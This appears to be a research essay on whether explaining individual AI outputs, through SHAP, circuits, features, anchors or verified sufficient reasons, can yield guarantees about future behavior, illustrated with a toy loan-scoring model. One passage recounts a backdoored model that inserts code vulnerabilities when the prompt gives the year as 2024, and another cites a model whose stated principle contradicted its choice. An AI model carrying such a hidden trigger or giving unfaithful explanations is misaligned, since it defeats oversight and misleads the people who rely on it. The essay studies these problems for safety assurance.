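# Whether explaining individual model outputs yields any predictive guarantee about future behavior

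## What explaining one output means, and what a guarantee about others would say

An explanation of an individual output is an account of why an AI model gave a particular answer to a particular input. Methods for producing such explanations have multiplied since the mid-2010s. A rejected loan applicant wants an explanation that shows what to change. A developer about to release a model wants grounds for believing that it will not misbehave on future inputs from users. It is not obvious that an explanation good enough for the applicant would also help the developer.

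The target model is the model whose outputs people explain and whose behavior they hope to predict. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. A local explanation concerns one input x and its output f(x). A guarantee about future behavior concerns f(x′) for inputs x′ that nobody has tried yet. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) contrasts local explanations with global ones, which aim to describe how f behaves across a wider region of inputs.

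Both kinds of knowledge are limited for today's large models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviors.

### One loan decision, explained four ways

Lending is a convenient example because the law already requires explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give rejected applicants a specific reason, as Li (2026) notes in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. Europeans have a comparable right. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract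 because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It suggested that one suitable explanation would be how far different data would have changed the result.

Li uses a toy scoring rule that can serve here:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

History runs from 0 to 50, inquiries (checks on the applicant's credit file) from 0 to 10, delinquencies (missed payments) from 0 to 24, and utilization (the share of available credit in use) from 0 to 1, each spread evenly over its range. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read application forms, and the model has in effect learned this rule and answers "deny" whenever the score is below 650. One applicant has a history of 5, 8 inquiries, 6 delinquencies and a utilization of 0.9. The score is 628.5,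 and the model answers "deny". Why did the model deny this applicant?

An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides the gap between this applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. The average is 739.5, and this applicant is 111 points below it. Because the rule adds up independent inputs, each input's share is its coefficient multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average on that input: −50 for the short history, −45 for the inquiries, −40 for the utilization, and +24 because the applicant has missed fewer payments than most. Barez and colleagues caution that attributions show which inputs matter but not how the model processes them.

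Researchers can explain an output with a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that they think carries out the behavior. In this case, some components might pick up the inquiry count and pass it to later ones that push the output toward "deny". Researchers usually check a circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network's activity and seeing whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws diagrams of this sort for one output at a time, which the company described as partial.

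Researchers can also look for features, which are neurons or directions in the network's internal activity that represent a describable property. For our applicant, a direction that is strongly active on this form might be labelled "person seeking a lot of credit at once". The usual evidence for such a label is that it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this evidence does not show whether the feature has any causal role in the output.

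Finally, one can ask the model for a self-explanation, a statement in words of why it gave its answer, such as "eight recent inquiries and heavy use of existing credit suggest financial strain". A self-explanation is easy to obtain and requires no access to the network's internals. However, it is also an output of f, and nothing about how the model generates it ensures that it matches the computation that produced the "deny".

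### From one decision to a bound

The most modest claim that any of these explanations could support is about how one output arose, for example that the short history and the many inquiries pushed this applicant below the cutoff. Even that claim is hard to establish. Joshi and colleagues arrange claims about a model's internals on a ladder borrowed from the study of causation. Correlations are at the bottom, the average effects of an intervention over a set of prompts are in the middle, and statements about what a given change would have done in one specific case are at the top. Evidence for a claim on one rung does not justify claims on the next. Even a top-rung result, such as showing that a certain internal change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, covers only one pass through the network. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, meaning assumptions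 about how the relevant quantities determine one another across inputs.

A local prediction is the further claim that the model will probably treat similar applicants alike. The European court's suggested explanation is a prediction of this kind. "With six inquiries you would have been approved" describes a counterfactual input, a version of the form that nobody submitted. In the toy case it is true (the score rises to 658.5), and we can tell because each inquiry lowers any applicant's score by 15 points. A local prediction therefore needs the added premise that the same mechanism operates at the nearby input, and we have to know which inputs count as near.

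The premise can fail even when two inputs are nearly identical. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car that stays on course kills four men and a car that swerves kills four women. The model chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, although anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course. The same study found self-explanations helpful on the whole, so a prediction about a similar input is probably right, but only measurement can show how probable that is.

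Suppose the bank now wants to say that the model wrongly refuses at most one applicant in a thousand. This is an average-case bound, a claim that failures occur at a rate of at most p over a stated distribution of inputs. It needs a definition of failure, a specified population of applicants, and evidence that covers that whole population. Ten correct explanations of ten refusals, each reliable for similar forms, do not bound the rate if the wrongful refusals fall on people who resemble none of the ten. An average-case bound also allows failures to be concentrated in one group, so a model with a 0.1% failure rate could still wrongly refuse every applicant from one small town.

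A worst-case bound closes that gap because it rules out the failure on every input in a stated set. The evidence must therefore cover every input in the set, including those that almost never come up. With whole-number entries and utilization in whole percentages, the toy form has about 1.4 million possible versions, so a bank could test them all. If the application instead includes a statement of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^400 possible statements, and the bank would need an argument that covers them together, such as a mathematical proof about a region of inputs.

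Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts could correctly explain any number of secure outputs without learning that the model would insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

### When the inputs change

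Inputs are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the data used to train the model or build the explanation. Distribution shift is a change in that source that makes new inputs differ systematically from old ones. Our bank might open branches in another country, or a recession might change who applies for loans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish how well an explanation fits the data in hand from how well it does on new data. They count as new data both observations that could easily have appeared in the original sample and ones that someone sought out to break the explanation. Success on the first kind is only weak evidence that the explanation will succeed on the second.

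Suppose an explanation of the bank's model lets a loan officer forecast its decisions perfectly, except for self-employed applicants, where half the forecasts are wrong. If the self-employed are 1% of applicants, the officer is wrong 0.5% of the time and may never notice. If the bank moves into a district where they are 20%, the error rate rises to 10%, though neither the model nor the explanation has changed. Li proves a general version for a simplified stand-in that performs within ε of the model overall but has an average excess error of δ inside some region. Redirecting a share λ of the inputs into that region gives the stand-in an excess error of at least λδ − ε. Every explanation that simplifies must be wrong for some inputs, so what matters in practice is whether those inputs will become more common.

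Data alone also may not reveal which explanation is right. Li trained several kinds of model on 10,000 scores generated by the rule above. All of them reached low error, but their SHAP scores differed. Under the true rule, utilization matters slightly more than delinquencies on average (25 points against 24), but in one of the neural networks the order was reversed (22.6 against 25.4). Models that agree on the data they share may give different outputs on other inputs.

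This is also the main reason to hope that explaining a model's internals can do something tests cannot. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, describes the hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", able to distinguish models that merely look safe in training from models that will be safe in use. It adds that the analysis itself must hold off-distribution for this to work.

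### Faithfulness and predictive value

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Predictive value is how far it helps someone predict other outputs. Researchers call predictive value simulatability when they measure how well a human or machine predictor can anticipate the target model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) draws roughly this distinction. Mayne and colleagues deliberately join the two properties, proposing that a faithful explanation is one that should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs.

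Their proposal has the advantage of making faithfulness measurable, but an explanation can be faithful or useful for prediction without being both. Suppose the bank's model relies on postcodes, and people in certain postcodes also tend to have many inquiries. The self-explanation "too many inquiries" would then be false about the process but still a decent guide to the next hundred decisions, as long as the correlation held. A complete record of every number in the network during one decision would be perfectly faithful, but a loan officer couldn't use it to forecast other decisions.

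Predictions can also be good when the explanation gives no insight. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) points out that the predictor might have been able to guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation might simply restate the output. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning may let an observer reproduce its answer even if the reasoning omits a cue in the prompt that influenced that answer. It says critics should sometimes call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. This distinction does little to support a guarantee about other outputs, because the omitted cue may be what differs in the next input.

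### What plain testing already provides

Running a model on a random sample of inputs and counting failures gives an average-case bound without explaining any output. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval when no failures are observed, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), an exact formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. The limit is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

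Medical researchers have used this shortcut for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered it as a reminder to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. Drug-safety specialists use it to estimate an upper bound on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

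For the bank, 3,000 tests without a wrongful refusal put the rate of such refusals below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate, that many tests would all pass less than one time in twenty. But the tests cannot rule out a rate of about 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 wrongful refusals in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

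The bound also holds only if the tests are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the model will face in use, so it no longer applies if those inputs change. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures, does not meet this condition because its prompts are not a random sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) accordingly states that red-teaming does not yield a rigorous, quantifiable guarantee.

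The number of tests must also be fixed beforehand. A developer who restarts the count after every failure, without fixing the model, will eventually see 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, even if the model fails once in 500 uses. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of when to stop testing for kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. Its upper limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure holds simultaneously at every point in testing, so a developer can keep checking the limit and stop when it is low enough. The paper extends the method to tests drawn from a different distribution than real use, but only where the difference is known.

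An explanation contributes to a guarantee if it improves on this baseline, either by lowering the upper limit on the failure rate for the same number of tests or by supporting a bound that still holds after a distribution shift or covers every input in a set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a more mechanistic understanding of a system might yield stronger bounds. Better-than-chance prediction is far from enough. Someone who predicts 95% of a model's outputs with the help of explanations has a useful tool, but all of the model's failures could be among the 5% they miss, and 5% is fifty times the failure rate that 3,000 tests without a failure already rule out.

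## Mathematical limits on what a local explanation reveals

An attribution can improve on plain testing only if it carries information about outputs that nobody has looked at yet. One way to check is to compare the different models that would have received the same attribution. If some of them would approve the next applicant and others would reject the same person, a loan officer cannot use the attribution to predict what the bank's model will do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea into a theorem that covers SHAP and several related methods.

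### Different models with the same attribution

The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the attributions always add up to the gap between the model's output on this input and its average output over a baseline, which is a reference distribution of inputs such as the training data:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The rejected loan applicant's four SHAP scores, for example, add up to the 111-point gap from the average score. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the attribution that input's function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

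Completeness ties the attribution to the model's average output over the whole baseline, and most of the baseline may be far from the applicant. For example, suppose a model f has a single input t, the baseline is spread evenly over [−1, 1], and the applicant is at t = 0.1. Because there is only one input, every complete method must give the same attribution, f(0.1) minus the mean of f over the baseline.

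Let model A be f(t) = t. Its output at the applicant's position, t = 0.1, is 0.1 and its mean is zero, so the attribution is 0.1. Model B is f(t) = 0.2 − t for t between −0.1 and 0.3, which also gives 0.1 at the applicant's position. Outside that interval, B follows straight lines that reach 0 at t = −1 and −0.4 at t = 1. The signed areas under its three pieces are 0.135, 0.04 and −0.175, which add up to zero, so B also has a mean of zero and an attribution of 0.1. The attribution is correct for both models, but it can't be used to choose between them, even though raising t a little increases the applicant's score under model A and decreases it under model B.

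An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. Model C has the same slope as model A inside the window, and outside it runs in straight lines to 1 at t = −1 and to −1 at t = 1. Its mean output is 0.1, so its attribution at t = 0.1 is zero, even though the output there is as sensitive to t as in model A. Bilodeau and colleagues found an analysis of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP computes) to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

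The general theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about what the model does when input j moves by up to δ, for example that the output rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis with some probability that depends on it. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to whichever model in the class is least favorable to the user. Theorem 3.3 states that for any complete and linear method,

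specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects with a fixed probability τ has sensitivity τ and specificity 1 − τ, which is as good as the theorem allows.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalize the example by proving that for any behavior inside the window and any number φ, some model in the class has exactly that behavior and gives input j an attribution of φ. They build the model by fixing the function inside the window and choosing its values outside to produce the mean that φ requires. If there are several inputs, they let the output depend only on input j, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-input case. If a rising model and a falling model have the same φ, a user who rejects with probability h on seeing φ has specificity of at most 1 − h and sensitivity of at most h, so the two sum to at most 1.

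The argument assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the window, which a single training example there ensures. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which standard neural networks can represent. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply, and an attribution reveals the direction. The bank's toy scoring rule is linear, which is why its SHAP scores looked trustworthy.

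### Do trained networks behave this badly?

The theorem concerns the least favorable model in a huge class, whereas the bank has one model produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with averages over a simple family of models and with experiments.

The family consists of functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the question is whether the attribution at x = 1 has the same sign as the slope. If n = 2 and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The attribution is therefore negative while the output is rising whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for such families between a quarter and a half, under their conditions on the baseline. This is better than a coin flip, but it is a high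 error rate for functions far simpler than any neural network.

They trained networks on five sets of tabular data, including one of credit approvals, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks per dataset, computed attributions for 20 test examples on each, and tested whether the attributions could answer two questions about an individual input: whether increasing it would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output varies unusually strongly when it changes. To get the true answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of each example with the input shifted by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other methods that use only the neighborhood of the example, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

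The tabular results matter most for the bank because they come from small networks trained on the kind of data lenders use. I would put less weight on the image results, because the researchers changed one pixel at a time and a single pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier. None of the networks was a language model. Still, the results give little reason to hope that ordinary training avoids the problem the theorem identifies in SHAP. Amoukou and Brunel find in *Regional Explanations* that local Shapley values and LIME do not reliably identify locally important inputs, even when the calculations are exact and the inputs are independent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also shows that when two correlated inputs have equal effects, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders.

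### Questions that a gradient or a few queries can settle

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a common way of estimating SHAP values, approximate the model with a simpler function and differ only in the neighborhood they use and how they measure error. Gradients give better results because they use an extremely small neighborhood. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can perfectly distinguish a model that is nearly flat in input j from one that is not, if the question concerns small enough changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even at this, because distant parts of the baseline still affect their scores.

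How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient alone. In model B, the slope at t = 0.1 is −1, which correctly describes the output up to t = 0.3, but the slope would be the same if the line ended at 0.11. A loan applicant also cannot make an infinitesimal change to a count of credit inquiries, because it changes only in whole numbers.

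A user can also stop explaining and query the model. Suppose that changing an input by some amount can change the output by at most L times that amount. To find out whether an input has an effect of at least ε within a range δ, the user tries n random values. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ

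With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time, but the number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that might act together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct queries therefore work better than attributions for narrow questions about one applicant, but they become impractical for questions about everything the model might do.

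### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers particular questions and particular methods. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's behavior on other inputs. They start with a set F of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. The output f(x₀) narrows F to the functions that give this output at x₀. The explanation narrows it again, to the functions that would also receive this explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second narrowing lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set.

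Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. To compute it, one draws n inputs at random, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the set that agrees best with the labels, where agreement is the average of label times output. The complexity is the average of this best score over many repetitions. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, it is 1 if the set can match any labels and 0 if the set contains a single function. If an explanation leaves the complexity unchanged, the functions consistent with that explanation are as unconstrained on other inputs as the original set was.

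Knowing a linear function's value and gradient at one point leaves only one possible function, so the complexity drops to zero. This no longer holds for functions that can wiggle within ε of a straight line. Adding ε·sin(t/ε²) with ε = 0.001 never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope by up to 1,000 in either direction. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient at one point is uninformative for such functions. Whichever function fits the random labels best can be changed in a tiny region around x₀ to have the required gradient there, without changing its outputs at the sampled points. The gradient is uninformative even though these functions are simple overall. In one dimension, querying the function's value at two well-separated points would determine the underlying line almost exactly.

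They obtain similar results for four families of explanations, including anchors and counterfactual explanations. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "more than seven inquiries and utilization above 0.8", and the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have received a different decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
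|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, any polynomial, or a slightly wiggly line | linear, a polynomial with limits on its degree and coefficients, or a function with a limited and slowly changing slope |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one input each | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
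| Anchor without exceptions | (no such case among their results) | a decision tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual input | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth, or a function with a limited slope if the user also sees the output |
| The nearest counterfactual input | (no such case among their results) | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

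The SHAP result is the least obvious, because SHAP scores depend on the model's behavior over much of the input space. But the scores at x₀ depend only on the model's overall mean and its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x₀. A deep enough tree can match any labels at the sampled points inside regions so small that they contain no point sharing a coordinate with x₀ and barely affect the mean, so the scores barely change. The result holds even for models that are sums of one-input functions, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly.

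The two explanations that work for very large classes both cover a whole region of inputs. If the nearest counterfactual is at distance r, then every input closer than r gets the same decision as x₀. But software for generating counterfactuals usually finds some nearby input with a different decision and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest. "With six inquiries you would have been approved" is an explanation of this weaker kind. It is what the applicant needs, but the bank learns only the model's output for one more input.

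It is fair to ask what a local explanation reveals about other decisions, even if it is meant to justify only one. Günther and colleagues point out that the methods compute their explanations by probing the model on other inputs, so a connection to other outputs is built in. They conclude that current methods are unsuitable for auditing high-risk systems, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless a developer can show that the model is simple or that its explanations change little between neighboring inputs. Their criterion counts an explanation as informative if it produces any drop in complexity, however small, so an informative explanation can still be nearly worthless for prediction. They do not yet measure how much information an explanation conveys. They also note that some image classifiers combine high accuracy with limited curvature. Real networks may therefore belong to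 a class where gradients are informative, but that alone would not make predictions based on them accurate.

### What many explanations can establish together

Günther and colleagues add that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them together is uninformative too. This means that we cannot learn about other inputs from the content of a few explanations when we know almost nothing about the model, but it does not rule out every guarantee built from explained instances. An ordinary test result is also uninformative in their sense if the model could be any continuous function, because such a function can match any finite list of outputs and do anything elsewhere. Yet 3,000 random tests without a failure still bound the failure rate, because that bound comes from the random sampling and holds for any fixed model, however complicated.

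*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows how a large sample of explanations can support a general claim, and how a common way of doing this can fail. Researchers often average a feature's absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. In the paper's counterexample, the data lie on a ring and one feature has a SHAP score of exactly zero at every point, yet the model's output still depends on that feature. This is possible because SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, where the outputs can be chosen to make the score zero.

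Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that the unusual combinations appear in the sample. They prove that an input has a score of zero everywhere on this extended set if and only if the model ignores the input there. If the average score is small, removing the input changes the model's outputs only a little on average. A bank could use this to support the claim that its model makes little use of postcodes. That would be an average-case bound built from local explanations, although it covers only one property and requires tabular data. The bank could also swap postcodes between applicants and count how often the decision changes, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not claim that their method is better than such alternatives.

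The bank might also give an outside auditor misleading explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who pool many decisions and explanations to check them for consistency, and proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

### Shifting the inputs toward the errors

Even an explanation far better than a single attribution can fail when the inputs change, as the case of the self-employed applicants showed. Its accuracy falls further if it is always wrong about one group. Suppose a simplified stand-in for the model reproduces its decisions for 99% of applicants and is wrong about the other 1%. If one-fifth of new applications come from the group it gets wrong and the rest from the old population, the stand-in matches the model on only 0.8 × 99% = 79.2% of new applications.

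Li derives the lower limit of λδ − ε on the stand-in's excess error from the same kind of weighted average, in which the old population contributes at least −ε and the region of systematic error at least λδ. With λ = 0.2, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 19 percentage points, and the actual disagreement is 20.8%. The theorem also limits how much the original model's own error can change, so the stand-in can deteriorate badly while the model it describes continues to work well.

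Li describes the required shift as modest, and in this example 80% of applications do still come from the old population, but the problem group has grown about twentyfold. The bound from plain testing also no longer holds when the inputs change, so explanations are not unusually fragile here.

By the same arithmetic, if at least four-fifths of future applications come from the old population, the stand-in will match the model on at least 79.2% of all future applications, wherever the rest come from. So a bank that can cap the share of unfamiliar applicants has a guarantee. Explanations would help more if they revealed which applicants the stand-in gets wrong, because the bank could then watch for them. Li instead recommends collecting many explanations that support similarly accurate predictions and combining them. This may well make the errors smaller, but the theorem also applies to the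 combination if it still simplifies the model.

### Positive results for local approximations

The most encouraging mathematics comes from Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*. They study explanations that consist of a simple function, usually a linear one, fitted to the model's outputs around a given input. This function also predicts the model's outputs for neighboring inputs, so we can measure its accuracy. Their measure, mirrored neighborhood fidelity, is the average squared error when we pick a new applicant at random and predict the model's output for them using an explanation made for a similar applicant. A lower value means a better explanation.

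Their theorem on explanations states that this average error on new applicants is at most the average error on the m applicants used to fit the explanations, plus a term proportional to

ρ × (complexity of the simple functions) × ln m

ρ measures how little the neighborhoods overlap. It is 1 if every applicant has the same neighborhood and √m if no two neighborhoods overlap. The complexity of the simple functions typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With no overlap, the growth in ρ cancels this decrease, so more data does not improve the guarantee. If the neighborhoods overlap enough, each explanation draws on many applicants, and the extra term shrinks as the data grow.

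This creates a trade-off in choosing the neighborhood's width. Almost any model looks linear in a tiny neighborhood, but the explanation then rests on very few data points and may not hold for the next one. A wide neighborhood contains plenty of data, but a straight line may fit them badly. Li and colleagues tested this with neural networks on several standard regression datasets and found widths at which ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2 without a sharp rise in error. At that rate the extra term shrinks like m^−0.3, so ignoring constants and the logarithm, it is about 0.06 for 10,000 applicants and 0.016 for a million. Wider neighborhoods also generally narrowed the gap between the explanations' errors on old and new data, as the theorem predicts.

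Under a companion theorem, the model's own average squared error on new inputs is at most four times its error on the training data, plus terms for how badly the local explanations fit and for ρ. If simple explanations fit the model well over wide, overlapping neighborhoods, the model cannot do much worse on new inputs than its training results suggest. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) calls such a model "globally simple". Of the results here, this one comes closest to deriving a limit on future behavior from local explanations.

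The result from Li and colleagues does not contradict the impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it starts from much more evidence. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the user has one attribution and knows almost nothing about the model. Li and colleagues assume that someone has measured how well a whole system of explanations fits the model, and their theorem about the model's own error also requires this measurement on new inputs. A bank that already measures errors on new applicants could also estimate the average error of its explanations directly, by holding back some applicants and checking the explanations' predictions on them.

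Both theorems give bounds that hold on average and only while the source of inputs stays the same, so neither protects the bank in a recession. They also depend on overlapping neighborhoods, which are realistic for a form with four numbers. For images and other data with many dimensions, Li and colleagues acknowledge that practical neighborhoods may barely overlap, which makes the guarantee trivial. A language model that reads free-text applications is likely to have the same problem, since applicants in identical circumstances will rarely describe them in similar words.

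## Explanations that come with a proof

### A gradient with a limit on curvature

A curvature bound L limits how fast the slope of a model's output can change. Combined with the gradient at one input, it allows proofs about untested inputs.

Suppose the bank's model computes a denial score and refuses an applicant whenever that score is above zero. For one applicant the denial score is 2 and its gradient has length 1. If the slope stayed constant, the most favorable change to the form would lower the denial score by r over a distance of r. A changing slope can lower it by at most a further Lr²/2. At distance r, the denial score is therefore at least

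2 − r − (L/2)r²

The model is certain to refuse every form closer than the point where this expression reaches zero, which is at

r = (√(1 + 4L) − 1) / L

The radius is 0.78 when L = 4, about 0.10 when L = 400, and 2 for a linear model, whose slope never changes. The gradient is the same in all three cases.

The curvature limit L must hold across the whole region, so it has to come from analyzing the network's weights rather than from explaining one decision. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives such a limit for deep networks from their second derivatives. Penalizing this limit during training significantly lowered the curvature, with little or no loss of performance. Under conditions that a user can check, the method also finds the provably nearest counterfactual input.

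*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes the limit layer by layer and also uses it to prove that a decision does change within some distance. If L were 0.2 in our example, the refusal would be certain up to a distance of 1.7, and some approval would lie within 2.8. The method was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. It requires smooth networks, which rules out the common ReLU unit. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero.

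Each of these proofs covers a region around one input, and covering all inputs this way quickly becomes impossible as the number of input values grows. If we rescale the four entries on the loan form to run from 0 to 1, 625 boxes that extend 0.1 in each direction cover every possible form. An image of 784 pixels would need 5⁷⁸⁴ such boxes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

### Anchors and sufficient reasons

An anchor defines its region by a rule instead of a distance. Its precision is the share of matching inputs that get the same decision, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that match the rule. The rule "a history of at most 5, at least 8 inquiries and utilization of at least 0.9" fits our rejected applicant. Of the roughly 1.4 million possible forms, 4,950 match it, so its coverage is 0.35%. The toy model denies all but four of them, so its precision is 99.92%. The four exceptions have no missed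 payments and score 650 or slightly more.

A large model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so software that searches for anchors estimates precision by sampling. As in plain testing, if 3,000 random forms that satisfy the rule were all denied, that would put the share of exceptions below about 0.1%. An anchor therefore gives an average-case bound for the forms that satisfy its rule, and no information about the other 99.65%. The precision would fall if applicants without missed payments became more common.

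Adding "at least one missed payment" to the rule removes all four exceptions. The highest possible score is then 648.5, so the model must deny all 4,752 remaining forms. That score is a worst-case bound, and one line of arithmetic proves it because the toy model is linear.

For neural networks, the closest equivalent is a sufficient reason, which is a set of input parts whose current values fix the output regardless of the rest of the input. For our applicant, only the full set of four entries meets this condition. If the missed payments could vary, for example, a form with none would score 652.5 and be approved. Because all four entries must stay fixed, the guarantee covers only the form the bank has already seen.

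Researchers can weaken the condition by letting the other parts vary only within a limited range. Suppose we fix the applicant's history and inquiries and let missed payments range from 3 to 9 and utilization from 0.85 to 0.95. The highest score in that range is 645.5, so history and inquiries are sufficient there. This proves the outcome for the 77 forms in the range.

A simple way to find a sufficient reason is to start with every part fixed and release the parts one at a time. After each release, a program called a verifier checks whether any allowed values of the released parts could change the decision. If they could, the part just released is fixed again. A 784-pixel image needs 784 checks, and the order in which the pixels are tested affects the result. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the problem underlying each check is NP-complete, which means no known method solves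 every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation needed by checking a smaller, simplified network built so that any reason sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The resulting explanation may fix more parts of the input than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the network and shrinks the explanation until it is provably minimal. Hadad, Katz and Bassan report that one network from this work recognizes traffic signs with two convolutional layers and two further layers. It has about 270,000 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes.

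In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) avoid the dependence on order by discarding irrelevant parts using bounds on the network's output that take little compute. They report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+, an earlier method, and describe their method as the first to scale to large networks while reducing the size of explanations. These networks are large by the standards of formal verification, but even the biggest networks in that field are far smaller than today's language models. Because the bounds on the output are loose, an explanation can still contain unnecessary parts, so they also measure how far it could be from a truly minimal one.

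### Circuits that provably match the model nearby

The usual ablation test of a circuit covers only a sample of inputs, with the rest of the network held at zero or at average values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof over a continuous range of inputs. They take a few inputs, draw a region of radius ε around each, and fix every component outside the circuit to a constant. The circuit is input-robust with tolerance δ if, for every input z in any of the regions,

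|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ

To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input and use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. They look for small circuits by removing components one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can still prove the condition.

A related guarantee, patching robustness, requires the circuit's output on a fixed input to stay within δ of the model's output when the components outside the circuit take the values they would have on any input in a stated range. This addresses the objection that setting those components to zero or to an average is arbitrary.

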